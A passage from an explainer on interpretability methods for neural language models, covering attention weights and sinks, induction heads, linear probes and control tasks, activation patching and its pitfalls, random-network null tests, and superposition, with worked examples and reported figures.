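As a final test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. Its F1 scores depended on where the weights came from:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
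| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped a different model find useful words, so they were not arbitrary. But this doesn't establish that they caused the BiLSTM's own predictions. A BiLSTM could put most of its attention weight on the most informative word even if every other hidden state already supported the same prediction.

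The two sides were partly using different standards. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a source of explanations that are plausible but not necessarily faithful. They agreed that the adversarial attention distributions should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from the weights.

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) traced the unfaithfulness of attention to how the recurrent network is trained. Training a sentiment classifier does not reward it for keeping each word's identity in the hidden state at that word's position. Tutek and Šnajder added training objectives that do, such as penalizing the distance between a word's embedding and its hidden state, or having the network predict masked words. They conclude that such training can make attention a more faithful guide to what the model did.

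These results don't transfer directly to a modern language model. A transformer has many heads in each layer, and its residual stream carries information past all of them. Changing one head's attention weights may therefore matter even less than it did in the BiLSTM, but it may matter a great deal if later layers depend on that head.

### Why a weight is not an influence

A transformer head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector before adding anything to the stream. The contribution from position $s$ to position $t$ is

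$$c_{t,s} = A_{t,s}\, W_O v_s, \qquad \|c_{t,s}\| = A_{t,s}\, \|W_O v_s\|$$

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose transformed value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, but a heat map of the attention weights would make the first look more important.

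In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of value vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that many BERT heads put large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the value vectors for [SEP] were usually short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The short vectors largely offset the large weights, so the marker contributed little.

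For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06, and within a typical head the lengths varied by about 22% around their average. The weights are therefore a better guide to the size of contributions among ordinary words than for special markers. Even so, the heat map doesn't show that BERT's value vectors were shorter for common words than for rare ones, while its attention weights had almost no relation to frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths were also more accurate than the weights for matching words with their translations.

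The length of a token's contribution doesn't show its direction. If one token contributes (0.5, 0) and another contributes (−0.5, 0), both have length 0.5 but their sum is zero. A large contribution can also push the model away from its answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) looked for such cases by removing the item with the largest attention weight and checking whether the model became more confident in its original answer. The model became more confident in 31% of cases for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images.

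Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients reduced these failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. The chain rule explains why this helps. If $y$ is the model's score for its answer and $g_t$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the head's output at position $t$, then

$$A_{t,s}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{t,s}} = g_t \cdot c_{t,s}$$

The result includes the value vector and depends on whether the contribution raises or lowers the score. It is still an estimate based on small changes, so it may not match the effect of removing a whole token, which is a large change. Liu and colleagues found that almost all the methods they tested became less reliable in models with more layers.

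### A position is not always a word

After an early head copies information from "Rome" to the position of "capital", a later head can retrieve it by attending to "capital". The later head's attention pattern then shows no link to "Rome".

Abdelhalim and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use attention to study how language models represent abstraction. They wanted to interpret a large weight between "Labradoodle" and "dog" as evidence that a head relates a breed to its category. But when they traced the residual stream, they found that each position soon became a mixture of several others. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had dropped substantially.

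Attention heat maps still looked linguistically structured after researchers shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the scores from which the model computes its attention weights, and swapped positions. A plausible heat map is therefore poor evidence that an attention head represents a relation between two words.

The paper gives no figures for these attention experiments, so the size of the effects is unclear. A lower cosine also does not prove that the vector at a position has lost the identity of its word, because it may keep that identity in one direction while gaining a lot of other information. Some of the structure that remained after shuffling may have been real, because a head that always puts its weight on the previous position produces the same diagonal line for any sequence of words. The experiments are evidence against reading each line on an attention map as a relation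 between words, but the map still shows which positions the head drew on.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists other examples, including the first token of a text, punctuation marks and, in vision models, patches of background. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads. Su and colleagues stress that a token with a large weight is a sink only if it also contributes little. A heat map of attention weights therefore can't distinguish a sink from a token that matters.

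The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't put zero weight on every token when the text contains nothing relevant to it. It can get nearly the same effect by putting almost all its weight on a token with a very short value vector. If the first token has a weight of 0.98 and a value vector of length 0.01, it adds less than 0.01 to the residual stream, and the other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.02.

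*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models can't solve some tasks without attention sinks. In the proof's task, every sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the starting token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

Suppose a model with one attention layer solves this task almost perfectly but, at some position other than the trigger, puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens. The output at that position has to be close to zero, so the matrix $W_O W_V$ must shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But the model uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it has to preserve their content to compute the average. The matrix can't do both, so the model has to put the weight elsewhere. It can put it on the starting token, which has no content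 to preserve and can be mapped to zero.

For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, if the worst-case error is small enough, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the starting token has an attention weight of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every position other than the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to one. Small trained models developed sinks with softmax attention but not with ReLU attention.

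The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo based it on heads that other researchers found in language models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the starting token. A head in Llama 2-7B has varied attention patterns on code but puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text. The theorem explains why such heads would need a sink, though it does not show that every sink serves this purpose.

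An attention heat map does not show how a model selects the token it attends to. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, investigated this in the smallest GPT-2 model. Averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text put 56% of their attention on the first position. Erasing the first token's identity left this figure unchanged, but giving that token the second token's position vector reduced it to under 2%. In this model, the first word of a heat map is therefore bright because of its position, not its meaning.

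The sink in GPT-2 depends on a constant that the model adds to its queries, how the first MLP transforms the position vector, and the matrix that produces the keys. Removing only the constant reduced the attention on the first position to 25%. Many newer models have sinks without such a constant, so their sinks must arise in some other way.

An attention sink can distort a heat map in two ways. Suppose a head gives five tokens the weights 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, only the first token stands out, even if most of the head's output comes from the second. If the researcher leaves out the first token and rescales the rest, the weights become 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the head seems to focus strongly on the second token, even if the head is adding almost nothing to the stream. The lengths of the tokens' contributions show which heat map is misleading. Averaging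 over heads makes the problem worse, because the sinks can hide a few heads that are doing something specific.

Gated attention offers another way to switch a head off. In a common version, the model computes a gate $z_t$ from the input and multiplies the head's mixture of values by it, entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{head}(h)_t = W_O \Big( z_t \odot \sum_s A_{t,s}\, v_s \Big)$$

If a head's gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing wherever its attention weights fall, so it no longer needs a sink. Su and colleagues describe gating as a way of reducing sinks that also improves performance. Gating makes attention maps cleaner, but researchers also have to check the gates, because a head may put 0.9 of its weight on an interesting word while its gate blocks the output.

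### Following information from one position to another

Attention patterns are much more useful for tracing how information moves between positions. If a head pays almost no attention to a position, it takes almost nothing directly from it, unless the value vector there is exceptionally long. The pattern therefore narrows down the possible routes, and the head's learned weights can show what information the head moves along them.

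Each of a head's two parts comes down to a single matrix product. In models that add position information to the embeddings, the score that determines the attention weight is, before scaling,

$$q_t \cdot k_s = h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_s$$

The query-key part, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which combinations of information at $t$ and $s$ produce a high score. The output-value part is $W_O W_V$. Many recent models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, so the score also depends on the distance between the tokens.

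Induction heads show how the two parts work together. They help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found them in models with only two attention layers. Suppose a model has to predict the next word after "Ada Finch sang. Later Ada", where each word and the full stop is one token.

1. At "Finch", a head in an early layer puts its weight on the previous position. Its output-value part copies the identity of "Ada" into the stream at "Finch", which now also records which token came before it.
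2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys draw on the record of the preceding token, so the best match is the position of "Finch".
3. The induction head's output-value part copies the identity of "Finch" to the second "Ada", which raises the probability that the model predicts "Finch".

On a heat map, the induction head links the second "Ada" to "Finch" because "Finch" came right after the first "Ada". The same mechanism works on random tokens, so this link is not evidence that the head has learned to connect first names with surnames. If a block of $n$ random tokens appears twice, an induction head at position $t$ in the second copy puts its weight on position $t - n + 1$, one place after the earlier occurrence of the same token. This produces a diagonal stripe that researchers can look for without interpreting any words.

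The stripe is evidence only about the query-key part. A head with the same pattern could lower the probability of "Finch" if its output-value part had the opposite effect. The map also does not show that an earlier head supplied the record that made the match possible. To confirm the whole explanation, a researcher has to examine what each head writes and test what happens when the earlier head's output is removed.

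### Explaining attention by what it connects

Even a pattern that looks uninformative can be part of a clear explanation. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that spread their weights over a large part of the text. Gibson split each weight into a factor for position and a factor for the token:

$$A_{n,i} \approx \frac{\mathrm{pos}_{n,i}\;\mathrm{content}_{n,x_i}}{\sum_{j \le n} \mathrm{pos}_{n,j}\;\mathrm{content}_{n,x_j}}$$

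Here $n$ is the current position and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. Both factors also depend on the current token. The approximate patterns typically place only about 5% of the weight differently from the real ones.

For six heads with broad patterns, the sum in the denominator was fairly stable across texts, so Gibson could estimate it from a single sample text and treat it as a constant. Every token in the vocabulary then makes a roughly fixed contribution to the input of each neuron in the first MLP, and the heads together sum these contributions, giving more weight to recent tokens. A researcher can calculate the contributions from the model's weights without searching a large collection of texts.

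This method found hundreds of neurons that respond to the character of the surrounding text. For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "British", "favour", "colour" and "centre", and those with the lowest include "Texas", "favor", "color" and "center". The heads pass on weak evidence from many words about whether the text is in British or American English, and the neuron combines it. A heat map of any one head would show only faint attention spread across the text.

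The method works best in the first layer, where each position still contains little information beyond its own token. Gibson also fixed the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of the context. The approximation was less stable for unusual texts such as programs. The result shows that attention can have a readable explanation in a small model, but not that the same simplification works in deeper layers.

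In later layers, researchers can use features in place of tokens. If the stream at $t$ is approximately a sum of feature directions $\sum_i a_i d_i$, and the stream at $s$ is $\sum_j b_j d_j$, the attention score also splits into a sum:

$$q_t \cdot k_s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j$$

Each term is the part of the score that comes from one pair of features. In the induction example, a large term would pair "the current token is Ada" with "the previous token was Ada". This explains why the weight is high, which the attention pattern alone does not show. But the explanation depends on the quality of the features, and a large score does not always produce a large weight, because the softmax compares it with the scores of all the other positions.

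### Layers without a softmax map

Some recent models replace part or all of their softmax attention with recurrent layers or linear attention, which summarise the text so far in a state of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, the layer adds a product of the value and the key to its state $S$ at each position, and then multiplies the state by the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_t q_t = \sum_{s \le t} (k_s \cdot q_t)\, v_s$$

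The number $k_s \cdot q_t$ acts much like an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the numbers don't have to sum to one. If two positions have coefficients of 2 and −1, for example, a normal heat map can't show them as shares of attention. Many versions also decay the state or overwrite parts of it, so the effect of an early token depends on everything the layer has processed since. In a model that mixes these layers with softmax attention, the softmax attention maps cover only some of the routes by which information can travel between positions.

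## Does the network use the information that a researcher finds in it?

Whether a hidden state contains a piece of information, how easily that information can be read out, and whether the network uses it are three separate questions. A language model's hidden states contain a great deal of information that is hard to read out, and some of the information that researchers can read out easily has no visible effect on the output.

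### Different prompts leave different hidden states

Some steps in a transformer discard information when taken alone. A ReLU turns both −3 and −8 into zero, and an attention head can produce the same average from different sets of values. One might therefore expect two different prompts to end in the same hidden state now and then. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this has probability zero in a broad class of language models. If $h_L(s)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, then for any two prompts that fit in the model's context window,

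$$s \neq s' \implies h_L(s) \neq h_L(s')$$

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. The proof takes two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. If every part of the model is smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve in a plane has no area. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. For prompts that differ early on, in one such setting an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

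The theorem requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models. No two final states coincided, and the smallest distances between them were far above $10^{-6}$, the threshold for a collision.

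They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt exactly from the hidden states of one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded state there, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of ten tokens, this takes at most 500,000 trials, although there are $50{,}000^{10}$ possible prompts. SIPIT needs the state at every position. The last state alone also determines the prompt, but the researchers left finding an efficient way to recover it to future work. The guarantee of exact recovery covers only states that real prompts produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input generated to approximate a model's output may not resemble the original input at all.

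If a researcher can recover a prompt's wording from the last hidden state, they can also recover every property that depends only on the wording, including whether the prompt has an odd number of vowels. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about the model just by finding such a property there.

### Linear probes and control tasks

It is more informative to ask how easily a property can be read out. The usual tool is a linear probe, which turns a hidden state $h$ into probabilities for a set of labels:

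$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b)$$

A researcher records hidden states for labelled examples, trains $A$ and $b$ on some of them without changing the network's weights, and measures accuracy on the rest. With two labels the probe reduces to $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability, so training means finding one direction $w$ that separates the two groups. Attention heads and MLPs also start by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so they could directly detect a property encoded this way.

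A stronger probe adds a hidden layer, with $g$ standing for ReLU:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

An MLP probe can find properties that no single direction captures, but it can also compute them itself. For example, if a hidden state records in separate directions whether a sentence is negative and whether it is a question, the probe could learn to predict whether exactly one is true, even if the network never combines the two. Given enough training data, a large enough probe could learn any property of the prompt.

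Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Raven" might always count as a verb and "under" as a plural noun. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only memorise each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

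| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most common way to regularise probes, didn't reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

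Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes the usual tag for each word.

This explanation also implies a weakness in the method. If word identity is easier to read in one layer, control accuracy there depends partly on the hidden states and not just on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that uses a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. The probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is still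 a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy.

### Readable information that has no visible effect

Even a selective linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes could accurately predict properties a model didn't need for its task. Such a property may be left over from the token embeddings. Probes can also find information that the model fails to express. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions earlier experiments in which probes recovered the correct answer from hidden states although the model had produced a false one.

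*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether the directions that linear probes use to read a variable from a model's activations also affect the model's answers. It examined six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight points during training. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one) of at least 0.99. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had no more effect than random ones in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, made the answers worse in four, and improved them in one.

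The early failures are not very surprising, because the larger models' own answers were barely better than chance at the start, so there was little behaviour to steer. The later failures are more informative, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers reached an AUROC of 0.968 by the end, yet adding the probe's direction still had no clear effect. The model may still have used the variable, since a probe finds any direction that separates the examples, and the model may use the same information along a different one. Xun also tested additions at only one place. The experiment is best taken as evidence against assuming that a direction that works for reading will also work for steering.

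### Removing and replacing activations

Testing whether a network uses information requires intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then fails at a task, it depended on that activation, or on the activation staying within its usual range. Zero may be far enough outside that range to disrupt later layers even if they don't use the information in the activation. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss.

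Activation patching uses a value from another input instead. To test where a model keeps the identity of a city, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "Rome is the capital of" and save one activation, such as the residual stream at "Rome" after layer 10.
2. Run it on "Cairo is the capital of", but replace the activation at the same place with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now predicts "Italy" instead of "Egypt".

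A switch to "Italy" is much better evidence than a fall in the probability of "Egypt", which almost any damage could cause. But successfully patching a whole activation mainly shows where the information is. If the researcher patches the last position after the final layer, the output must change to "Italy", because the prediction depends on nothing else.

Subspace patching is more specific. It replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length one. If $h_A$ is the saved activation and $h_B$ the one to change, then

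$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h_A = (3, 4)$ and $h_B = (4, -3)$, the dot products of $h_A$ and $h_B$ with $v$ are 5 and 0, so the patched activation is $(4, -3) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1)$. It matches $h_A$ along $v$ and $h_B$ along the perpendicular direction. If the patch changes the network's answer as predicted, $v$ appears to carry the relevant property.

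Researchers often measure success by interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. A more sensitive measure is the change in the gap between the logits, or raw output scores, of the two possible answers. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern of activity a representation only if it can be decoded reliably and has the expected effect on behaviour. Barez and colleagues set a similar standard for features.

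### Can a patch succeed for the wrong reason?

A patched activation such as (7, 1) may be one that the network never produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

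The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. The hidden states for inputs 1 and 5 are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second state into the first. Replacing $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch uses the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which is normally zero.

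MLP layers in transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues tested the layer-8 MLP on sentences such as "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to", where the answer is "Ana". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on which name came first and that this MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect, in this case making the model choose the repeated name, "Ben".

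| What they patched | Fall in the logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the gap reversed on average. In the MLP, replacing one direction had a far larger effect than replacing the entire activation, and removing the part that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of that effect. The residual stream direction passed the corresponding test, still flipping 63.1% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction creates a signal that the model doesn't normally use, while the residual stream direction is faithful. The same effect may explain why researchers can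 sometimes edit a fact in a model by changing a layer that doesn't store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the test for ignored parts to $h_3$ in the toy network, the direction that both sides consider faithful. Once they removed the part that the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appeared to reject a good direction.

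That figure holds only if the remaining vector keeps its shortened length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, returns the output to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the toy distinction artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that the roles can't be swapped this way in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

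The sides also disagree about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues see a flip rate of 4% as a failure to find anything, and note that a logit gap that was tiny to begin with can halve without changing any answers. In GPT-2, though, the average gap was about 3.5, and halving that cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components with effects of this size could together flip the answer.

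The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 itself. The reply reproduced the result that DAS finds the name-position signal in the residual stream at layer 8 and almost nothing in the MLP. It also fairly criticized a separate experiment on factual recall, in which the original study trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that works only for its training pair explains little. Whichever side is right, it is a useful warning sign when a small part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole.

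### A flexible enough map can fit any network

DAS can test entire hypotheses about how a network works. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, finds a place for each of its variables in the hidden states, and checks whether changing a variable in the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. This approach, called causal abstraction, requires an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the hidden states so that each variable has its own coordinates. DAS normally uses a rotation, which assumes that the variables lie along directions.

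*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that hidden states preserve the input, which the injectivity theorem establishes for language models. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can recover both inputs from the swapped coordinates, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose a hidden state that makes the network produce it, so the map carries out the algorithm that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

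The proof shows only that such a map exists, and the paper describes it as an extreme form of overfitting. But in the paper's experiments, training also found maps that work on held-out examples. On the task with two names, these maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

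In practice, even the nonlinear map didn't fit every algorithm. On a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% interchange accuracy, apparently because the map was too small. But the results show that interchange accuracy means little unless we know how powerful the map was. Restricting the map to rotations avoids this problem, but it misses any variable that the network stores in a more complicated form.

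### Convincing results from untrained networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions with the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, causal methods and heat maps of important inputs gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

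They also ran three tests of their own, comparing each trained model with 100 randomised versions. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the average of BERT's hidden states. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomly initialised copies of BERT. This is probably because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average still records which words occur, and words like "awful" indicate the sentiment.

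With parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The randomised versions kept the trained token embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The final trained layers beat that lower figure by about 25 standard deviations, but the improvement was modest.

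These comparisons with random networks measure what the trained layers add. A layer that adds nothing may still contain information about sentiment or grammar, since a random network can preserve what was in the input. A researcher who wants to know whether a probe could work as a monitor may not care where the information came from, but the comparison is essential for claiming that the model has learned to compute something.

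### When several explanations fit equally well

False explanations can also come from sources other than randomness. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues give a simple example in which the evidence doesn't do this. A model copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by setting every node outside the circuit to 0.

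The circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. A further intervention distinguishes the three. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains.

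In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible explanations that met the criteria, even when the networks were random.

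The remedy in *Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions it has to answer, which explanations they allowed, and how they measured error. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them. They should also test the result against a null hypothesis, such as a network with random weights. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are scores from running the same method on $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is

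$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, none of which matches the real one, this gives 1/21, or about 0.048. For methods that work on a trained model, the test needs no further training.

The right null depends on the claim being tested. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the layers isolates the layers' contribution. Randomly rotating the activations is a sensible null for a claim about single neurons, but not for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score. None of these tests solves the problem of $A$ and $B$, because several explanations can fit a trained network equally well even if it outperforms every random one.

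### Controls to look for in a study

A study that reports that information is present should show how well the same property can be predicted from the input text or the token embeddings. *Before the Choice* treats this kind of baseline as part of what it means to find a representation, because the model's input and weights determine everything a hidden state contains.

Probes also need a control that tests for the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at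 each position unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The test examples should be new in the relevant sense. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which asks models whether one event causes another, pairs each question with its reverse and keeps both in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a probe could be trained on "Does rain cause floods?" and tested on "Do floods cause rain?", which involves the same two events.

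The basic control for an intervention is a random change of the same size at the same place. Researchers should also test a trained direction on examples they didn't use to find it, and compare its effect with that of patching the whole activation. If they trained an alignment map, the same search should fail on a network that can't do the task. They should report the range of results across random seeds and data samples, because one successful run doesn't show how often the method would find something different.

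## Why did researchers replace neurons with learned features?

Researchers can run probes and interventions on any unit inside a network, so they must first choose which units to study. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already in the network and the activation function makes features somewhat more likely to align with them during training.

Early work on image models supported interpreting individual neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the visual concepts that had a matching unit in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. When the researchers rotated the layer's axes at random, the count fell by 80%, so individual neurons were much easier to interpret than arbitrary directions in the layer.

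Neurons in language models were harder to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. GPT-4 may have missed good explanations for some of the others, and work from 2026 disputes how hard neurons are to interpret, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Superposition could explain this, and researchers could use sparse autoencoders to get around it.

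### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions. If three features are useful, the layer can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$$

When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The second and third features are absent, so their readings should be zero, and the −0.5 is interference from the first feature. A ReLU removes this interference by setting negative readings to zero, which gives the correct values 1, 0 and 0.

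Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature here. The first neuron's activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. Rotating the axes wouldn't help, because two axes can't line up with three directions.

The scheme works less well when several features are active together. With the first two active, the activation is (0.5, 0.866), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features appear, but at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

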